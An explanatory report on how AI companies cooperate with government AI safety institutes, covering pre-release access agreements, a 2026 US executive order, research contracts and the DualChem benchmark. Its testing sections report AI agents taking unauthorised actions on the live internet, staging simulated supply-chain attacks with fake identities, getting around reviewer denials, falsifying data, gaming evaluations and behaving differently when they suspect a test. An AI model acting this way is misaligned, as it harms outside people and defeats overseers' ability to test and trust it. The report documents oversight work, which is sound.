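# How companies work with government AI safety institutes: partnerships, consultation and advocacy

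## What is a government AI safety institute, and what power does it have over companies?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and drafts technical guidance for their developers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build. Most institutes have no legal power over these companies, so they can only try to persuade a company to share an unreleased model.

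*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three are government bodies that do technical work. Their mandate covers the safety of advanced AI, while other departments handle the rest of AI policy. None can make or enforce rules. Their main work is safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, and how it behaves, in a dangerous area such as cyber-attack or chemical and biological weapons. The institutes also research how to test models well, which is still a young science, draft procedures for others to follow, and act as go-between for governments, companies and academics.

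### Institutes, regulators and standards bodies

Garance Burke of the Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards for vehicles. It is a regulator, so it can make rules and enforce them. An AI safety institute does something like the crash test, but on models that companies have chosen to share, and it cannot order them to make changes afterwards.

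A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publishes technical practices that committees of experts, many of them from industry, have agreed on. Following these standards is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator later requires it.

Real bodies don't all fit these descriptions neatly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comes closest to a plain institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), leans towards standards. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that draws up voluntary standards and guidelines with industry. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that also does an institute's work. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU among the institutes,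 but it also supervises those models under the EU AI Act and can enforce the Act.

Some of the early critics whom Araujo and colleagues surveyed thought institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. Others thought institutes were too specialised and gave too little attention to fairness and bias or to national competitiveness.

### How the institutes began, and why their names keep changing

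Government AI safety institutes follow a British model. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to bring together its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The US government announced its own institute that month. Japan followed in February 2024, and the EU AI Office opened in early 2024. By October 2024 Araujo and colleagues could count seven jurisdictions with a body of this general type, the others being Singapore, France and Canada. China had an "AI Safety Network" of research organisations, but the government seemed to have little to do with it.

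Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to signal a focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime. In July 2026 it moved the institute from the science ministry, which it was abolishing, to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

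The American institute has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" and that commercial systems would remain secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, found the statement somewhat contradictory and saw emphasis shifting from safety to "secure innovation". Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more positive. He told MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the core mission would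 continue and that lawmakers now had to give the centre enough resources and authority to carry it out.

The second change came from a dispute over terminology that had little to do with the institute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explained that federal agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in their communications from then on, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one. The order's definition of SI includes everything that the statutory definition of AI covers. An "SI system" in a CAISSI document can therefore be any AI system under that definition, not only one more intelligent than people.

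CAISI most likely became CAISSI in the two weeks after the order, though the exact day is unclear. On 2 October Wiley Rein noted that NIST was still updating its wording. The new name was in use by 12 October, as it appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which reports plans to bring three of the centre's senior officials under White House staff.

Governments agreed to form an international network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the US hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, so this name has lost the word "safety" too. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they met company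 representatives in San Diego to compare methods for automated evaluations. The following February they published a list of practices they agreed on and questions still open, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). None of this binds companies, but it makes a developer who submits a model in two countries more likely to face similar tests in both.

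Australia's institute is the newest. It was still being set up on 25 May 2026, when the UK and Australian governments signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how they intend to cooperate. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the institutes aim to share information on new capabilities and risks and to do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions possible staff exchanges. What a company shows one institute may therefore influence the other's approach to testing, though neither government has said that the institutes will share companies' confidential material along with their findings.

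### What the US institute is supposed to do

CAISSI matters most to the leading American developers, and its mandate is unusually explicit about industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. A company that wants its model tested for weapons risks is supposed to be able to go to CAISSI instead of separately approaching the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. CAISSI coordinates with all of them on methods and evaluations.

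CAISI works with companies through voluntary agreements, which it may sign with developers and with outside firms that evaluate models. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps NIST write guidelines on measuring and improving security, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Much of its mandate concerns foreign AI. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and searches adversaries' models for back doors and other hidden behaviour.

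The last item on the list tells CAISI to represent US interests internationally and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI must also work for US dominance of international standards. The body that tests a company's model at home therefore has a duty to take the company's side in some disputes abroad. It also belongs to the same international network as the EU AI Office, which applies the kind of foreign law that an American developer might call burdensome.

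The second renaming did not change the centre's tasks. Apart from "SI" in place of "AI", this text is nearly identical to the one the US Department of Commerce issued in June 2025. The main difference is that it refers to NIST staff in general instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### Legal powers and money

That mandate doesn't let CAISSI demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Presidents of both parties have kept the arrangement voluntary. Under Joe Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. Trump signed an executive order on early access in June 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says the order "encourages" developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts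 set the period at 90 days. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported.

The table compares the two best-known institutes with the Japanese one and the EU AI Office. The American budget and the comparison with Britain come from ABC News, and the EU and Japanese budgets come from the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues.

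| Body | Home department | Legal powers over companies | Budget | Main way of working with companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements for testing and research; guidance drafted with industry |
| UK AISI | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | None | About eight times the US figure, so roughly $80 million a year | Voluntary access to models, often before release |
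| Japan AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None | Unclear in 2024 | Evaluations and light-touch guidance |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | €46.5 million to set it up | Legal supervision, and codes of practice |

The budget figures are rough. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for UK AISI "until 2030", which is far less per year than the newer comparison implies, so either the budget has grown or the two figures cover different things. The American figure is firmer. It was $10 million in 2024, when the institute had around a dozen staff, and it is still $10 million now.

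An institute without legal powers can still act alone in some ways. It can test any model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, have been published for anyone to download. NIST lists CAISI assessments of three recent models released this way by Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It also lists an agreement for CAISI to support AI evaluation in government purchasing, much of which is handled by the other party, the General Services Administration. A poor result there could cost a vendor business without any new law. But the leading American developers mostly keep their weights private, and nobody can download a model before its release. An institute needs the company's consent to test these models, which are the ones it most wants to see before the public does.

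### What each side lacks

Besides having limited access, institutes know less about a model than the company that built it. The engineers who trained it know how it behaves without safeguards, which tests were probably in its training data and which prompts bring out its full ability. An outside team with a few weeks and an ordinary user's account can easily miss a dangerous skill. The American institute's small budget makes this worse. On $10 million a year, CAISI cannot build its own frontier models to learn from, and it has to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies.

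Companies have the models and the engineers, but to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, a tester may need knowledge that governments keep secret. Companies cannot legally get that knowledge through hiring. CAISSI's own evaluations are unclassified, but its links to the defence, energy and intelligence agencies give it access to people who have such knowledge.

Credibility is also scarce, because a developer that declares its own product safe has an obvious interest in that conclusion, more so than a government tester. Araujo and colleagues write of the institutes' "state-backed legitimacy", which helps them bring governments together, and a company that cites an institute's tests gains some of that legitimacy. How much it gains depends on how independent the institute is. The same survey records that by 2024 some analysts were already complaining that the institutes'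 closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

Companies also have a reason to help draft an institute's guidance: a voluntary document can end up in a contract or a statute, and a sentence is much easier to change in a draft than in a law. If a company stays away, its competitors will shape the draft, along with critics who may know less about what is practical.

### The channels

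A company that wants to deal with an institute has five main routes.

- Under a model access agreement, the developer lets the institute test a model, often before release, on terms that the two have settled in advance.
- In joint research, the institute and an outside organisation develop a test or method together, as with DualChem, a benchmark of risk in chemistry and the subject of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
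- A consortium brings many organisations together under common terms, and NIST runs one with six task groups on different aspects of AI measurement and evaluation.
- Through public comment, anyone can send written responses to a draft, such as the CAISSI document on measuring how far AI systems increase people's abilities, which is open until 22 February 2027.
- Lobbying goes over the institute's head to the politicians who set its budget and powers, as when OpenAI urged policymakers in 2026 to give CAISSI more money and support.

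## How do developers give an institute access to a model before release?

Developers share unreleased models with institutes under voluntary written agreements. The developer supplies a version to test, the institute evaluates it and reports the findings, and the developer decides what to change. Companies and governments don't publish many of the terms, but official announcements, press reports and the safety documents that accompany new models reveal a good deal about the process.

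### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing and research agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that the institute's successor, CAISI, had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these let the centre evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and research AI security. NIST attributed the changes in the two older agreements to directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, but did not explain which terms had changed.

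By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total seems to include assessments made after release, and several evaluations may concern the same model, so it is not a count of models checked before launch. NIST did not name the models or give any results, and a halt in published US evaluations, discussed in a later section, makes the figure hard to check.

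### The terms, step by step

The company and the institute have to negotiate how the institute will protect what it receives. An unreleased model is one of a company's most valuable secrets, and a thief who copied its weights could run it without having paid to develop it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) lists confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure as subjects that a separate US scheme for early access was meant to cover. A company would presumably want to settle the same subjects with the American or British institute. If the two sides also plan to develop tests together, they may need a research contract, such as the American cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

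The institutes test for a narrower range of risks than "safety" might suggest. CAISI's agreements focus on capabilities and risks that affect national security, and are also meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. UK AISI's published tests from April 2024 covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. It has since added tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. A hospital will learn little from either institute about how often a model invents facts.

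The simplest form of access is the interface that customers use, with all the usual safeguards on. This is good for testing the safeguards, but it can hide what the model is able to do. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, for example, the tester doesn't learn whether it knows enough to help. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Testers may also get to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal why it did something.

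Some questions about weapons or intelligence methods would themselves reveal secrets, so officials cannot type them into a company's ordinary servers. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators from other parts of government can take part. These evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

NIST didn't say in its announcement how long CAISI gets with a model. Among outside testers in general, some get no access before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days. The length of access matters because testers may spend much of it setting up the tests and learning how to get the model's best performance.

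After receiving the results, the developer can fix a weakness, add a filter outside the model, or change nothing. NIST calls such changes "voluntary product improvements". The public often learns of an institute's findings from the developer's system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards published with the release, which gives the company the first chance to summarise what the government found. The institute may or may not publish its own report later.

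The developer formally decides whether to release the model, whatever the tests find. The public knows which five companies had agreements with CAISI by May 2026, what the tests are broadly for, and that they can involve weakened safeguards and classified settings. NIST's announcement omits how many days CAISI gets, which versions each company must supply, the rules on publication, and what happens if the two sides disagree about a serious finding. NIST describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, so the two sides may settle some of these terms separately for each model.

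### How UK AISI's access compares

UK AISI's access grew out of a testing agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and it started slowly. In May 2024, AISI reported that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. Later that year, it reported several such tests. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, both done before release.

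Access has since widened. AISI's list of publications includes November 2025 alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which examined whether the model would act against its developers' intentions. A research memorandum with Google DeepMind followed in December. AISI's partnership with Microsoft, which covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, dates from 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI's announcement.

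The British institute publishes more than the American one, though for a long time it rarely named the models it tested. Raconteur, a business magazine, found that the institute had published only two detailed evaluations by early 2026. It had also tested 22 unnamed models, making 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to carry out illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, and the institute recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These anonymous results are useful evidence about the industry but little help to a customer choosing between two products. In 2026 the institute began to publish more about named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

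UK AISI also tests versions with weakened safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. This testing led to an incident in July 2026. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took some, both in configurations that customers cannot buy.

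The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions and found no resulting harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. By 1 October it had changed the security of its test systems, but more work remained. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law. The incident complicates the case for giving testers more access. Testing a model without its filters shows more about its abilities, but the model is also more dangerous if the test environment leaks, and the institute becomes responsible for containing it.

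### The order of June 2026

While CAISI was signing its agreements, the White House was preparing a separate route for early access, prompted by Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The length of the review was an early point of dispute. Some companies wanted about 14 days, New Kerala (2026) reported in May, citing CNN. The review period in the order that Trump signed on 2 June is 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

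The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, with a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to such models. The Treasury led the benchmarking work with the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CAISI, which is supposed to be industry's primary point of contact, was not one of the three.

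A clause in the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this soon looked doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls forced Anthropic to remove both from public access. Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called them a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5.

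Two weeks later OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for a general launch. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and promised to work towards general availability as fast as possible. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

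The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar conclusion on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticised the lack of preparation and told Politico that the approvals were "almost vibes-based".

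The argument is strong on the practical effect but weaker on the legal form, because the order does not require anyone to submit a model and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export control powers that do not depend on a testing agreement. OpenAI described the limited preview as part of its continuing engagement with the government. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since a company that has just watched the government force a competitor's model off the market will find it harder to refuse a request for delay. The think tank accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and mainly objects that nobody outside the administration can check.

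### The framework that nobody may copy

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. The Office of the National Cyber Director had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. On 3 August the White House confirmed that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

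Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, explains that the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Officials therefore had a legal reason to withhold only part of it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, the White House went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but did not let them scan or photograph it.

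People briefed on the meetings described its main terms for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are exempt, and the framework is not to be read as restricting them after release.
- During a review of up to 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access.
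- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, instead of a single agency.
- Companies should preferably submit a version close to the one they will release.

The preference for a nearly finished model trades time for more relevant results. An early version may behave differently from the product, so tests on it can be out of date by launch. Testing a late version leaves the developer less time to act on the results, especially if the problem needs retraining instead of another filter. A 30-day limit makes the shortage of time worse, because the company will already have made plans for the launch.

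A month later, in a second report on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One person said the government's definition amounted to telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. This had become pressing after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

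Developers outside the meetings knew even less. Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller labs, and critics warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The framework also gives "trusted partners" early access to models, but their selection was not public either. A security company chosen as a partner could prepare its defences or products before competitors had seen the model.

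The White House still had not published the framework by 13 October, two weeks after it announced a separate voluntary safety accord. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the national security law journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) UK AISI would lose the most if it does, because American companies build most of the closed models it tests before release.

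### One model from access to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because both the company and UK AISI have published on it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. It was the first model to reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. In internal tests, it had broken out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

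OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes findings from UK AISI, so the institute had tested Astra by release day. Its staff could read the model's raw chain of thought. The card's account of the testing gives no start date or duration. The institute developed its test from recent cases of models attacking real open-source software. If the institute's own incident in late July was one of those cases, it had about five weeks to build the test, run it and report.

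The test gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The scenario was invented, and other language models simulated the websites, software projects and replies, so Astra could not reach a real target. The institute wanted to know whether the model would stay within the exercise or turn to outside systems.

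Astra sometimes acted out of scope. It carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It also created fake identities and made legitimate contributions to win the trust of a project's developers. This behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

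A second set of tests, on helping with AI safety research inside a simulated company, had better results. The institute found no sabotage and very few refusals.

Astra appears to respect limits better in OpenAI's own tests than in outside tests. The table compares some results from both. OpenAI's figures are from the highest reasoning setting.

| Tester | Behaviour measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
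|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked planted servers outside the assigned target | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Tried to get around a denial from an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| UK AISI | Went outside the exercise, internet not mentioned | Not given | 12% |
| UK AISI | Went outside the exercise, internet ruled out | Not given | 0.4% |
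| Apollo Research | Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI's main claim on release day was that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI published its own report, which found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both statements can be true, because the tests put the model in different situations. But the card's summary of UK AISI's findings did not compare Astra with older models, so readers did not see the least flattering result until the report came out 25 days later.

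OpenAI strengthened its protections before launching Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation during development, encryption of the model's saved versions, and an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The company also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which Astra operates tools. Internal and external teams searched for jailbreaks, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses they found and checked that old ones had not returned.

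The overview does not link any of these changes to UK AISI's results, and the card attributes some of the internal controls to the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to stress that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, again without crediting the institute. The public record therefore shows that a government body found a serious problem before release and that OpenAI disclosed it on the day of release, but not whether the finding changed the model.

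### What a short test can and cannot show

A test is most informative when it finds something, because the finding holds even if the testers didn't try everything. If a model completes an attack in a few days of testing, it has that ability, and more time could only reveal more. For example, in UK AISI's spring 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and expert testers also found a weakness in its safeguards.

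A clean result is much weaker evidence, partly for statistical reasons. If a model fails at a fixed rate p, the chance that testers see no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. After 500 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

Apollo Research, a private evaluator that also tested Astra before release, saw the model falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If it had done only 100 runs, the number it used for GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparison, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

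Apollo had only three days with a near-final version of Astra, two of them with a high volume of queries and a visible chain of thought. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. OpenAI disclosed the short access and the missing chain of thought in the system card but gave no reason for either. The card also includes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

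Apollo attributed this caution to the short testing window and the model's awareness of being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 50.6% of samples. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and running the same test for longer would not fix that. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a closed test environment used clues from its surroundings to identify the institute by name and infer who one of the human operators was.

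A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Astra's reasoning often suggested that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If the model attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 12% figure is weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. The institute was wary of relying on this explanation because, in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their permitted limits.

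Even measurements of ability depend on choices that a rushed team may get wrong. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, so a test with a low limit can underestimate a model. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts. Checking for both problems takes time and staff, and a review period that ends on launch day leaves little of either. When OpenAI released Astra, UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments to find out how much the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its actions.

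## How do joint research agreements and the NIST consortium work?

Testing that ends when a model launches leaves no time to improve the tests, so institutes also do longer research with outside organisations to develop better tests, tools or draft standards. Companies don't need a frontier model to take part. In the United States, the usual contract for this work is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), while UK AISI's research with Google DeepMind comes under a memorandum of understanding.

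### What a CRADA allows

Congress created the CRADA in 1986. The rules are in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code and apply to all kinds of federal laboratories, including plants that make nuclear weapons. The laboratory and its partner agree on specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. Both can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but only the partner can contribute money.

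The laboratory cannot pay the partner. The statute gives no reason, but it distinguishes a CRADA from a procurement contract, which agencies use to buy things, and from a "cooperative agreement", which they use to subsidise research while taking an active part in it. Each of those instruments has its own rules, and a laboratory that could pay its CRADA partners could presumably avoid those rules. A company therefore has to fund its own share of the research. That is easier for a large company than for a start-up, although the statute directs laboratory directors to give small firms "special consideration".

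A laboratory may accept money from its partner and use it to hire people for the project. These hires don't count towards the agency's staffing limits. This could be very useful to an institute as small as CAISI.

Ownership of an invention depends on who made it. If only the company's employees did, the company can keep it, and normally gives the government a free and permanent licence to use it. If a laboratory employee contributed, the laboratory can license or assign the patent to the company, and must offer the company the option of an exclusive licence for a field of use agreed in advance. The government keeps the right to use the invention in this case too. It can also make the holder of an exclusive licence share the invention with others, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the company isn't meeting.

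Secrecy probably matters more than patents for AI testing. A test is mostly questions and a scoring method, and it loses much of its value once developers train their models on it. The government must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a company brings to the project, and the statute sets no time limit on this duty.

The results of the joint research have weaker protection. The laboratory's director may keep them confidential for up to five years if they would have counted as a trade secret had they come from the company. This can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend the period to as much as 30 years for work that takes a long time to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. Even five years is a long time in AI, as ChatGPT did not exist five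 years ago. But the director doesn't have to protect the results at all, so a company that wants protection is better off agreeing on it before work starts.

Foreign companies can sign CRADAs too, but the statute favours businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture any resulting products mainly there. When a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director considers whether that country lets American organisations make similar agreements. The head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject a CRADA or require changes. Each agency must keep a record of its CRADAs, but the section doesn't oblige it to publish them.

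### Scale AI and DualChem

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and builds tests for developers and governments, signed a CRADA with the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The agreement has remained in place through both of the institute's name changes. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came from the company's early contacts with the institute. Scale could build good tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring the right people together. When Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, the government chose chemistry.

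The first benchmark came out on 28 October 2026, 20 months after the agreement. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the scope and question categories. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, then wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The benchmark's 600 questions cover subjects that include designing molecules, making and purifying them, and managing information.

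Every question is ambiguous, since it might come from a student trying to fix a failed experiment or from someone trying to do harm. Many older safety tests use openly harmful requests. A model can learn to refuse those without learning to judge ambiguous ones, which are harder and closer to what chemists really ask.

Scale ran more than 30 models on the benchmark. On average they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry on dual-use tasks. They scored around 32% by themselves and around 48% with a language model's help. Researchers call this gain "uplift", and it is more useful to a government than the model's own score because it compares what someone can do with and without the model. The assisted score is about the same as the average model's, so the participants may mostly have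 been repeating the model's answers. Sehwag's announcement doesn't give the number of participants, so the 16-point gain should be treated as a rough figure.

A model that answers chemistry questions more accurately is also a better tutor, so high accuracy isn't bad in itself. Scale's findings on refusals are more worrying. The models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then gave a substantive answer anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, had expected them to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low. "We actually don't see this dependency", she told FedScoop. The models' ratings of how serious a dual-use scenario was also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

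A developer therefore can't assume that a model that notices a danger will act on it. Sehwag suggests that refusals may not be a sufficient safeguard in complex cases. But a model that refused all 600 questions would be useless to honest chemists, and she accepts that safeguards have to be balanced against beneficial uses. A government can use DualChem to measure how a model handles that balance, but not to decide how many legitimate questions are worth refusing to block one dangerous one.

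Scale kept the test data private so that models could not learn the answers in training. Fenkell argues that governments need their own tests because models become too well adapted to those that circulate widely. But keeping the data private also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the questions are realistic or the marking is fair.

Fenkell says that the government has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions, and that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in any domain the government cares about. DualChem is research, but it also advertises Scale to the government as a possible customer. Scale also does evaluation work for private clients. One public benchmark in 20 months is slow when developers release new frontier models every few months. Some of that time presumably went into setting up a first project, and a second may be quicker.

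### Testing without handing over the data

On 27 March 2026, CAISI announced a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for organisations that want to compute together without showing each other their data. The parties to model testing agreements are also reluctant to share data with each other.

OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data that stays on its owner's machines. The researcher sends a program to run there, and the owner can inspect the program before it runs and release only the result. An AI evaluation can be harder to arrange, because the model and the questions may both be secret and belong to different organisations. The research under the CRADA is meant to make rigorous testing possible in such cases.

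NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions national security, but its example is measuring how much AI raises productivity at work. An employer's records might show this better than any laboratory test, but few employers would want to send them to a government agency. If the method works, a company with useful data but no model of its own could contribute to an evaluation without handing over the data. CAISI intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards and recommendations, but has not given a timetable.

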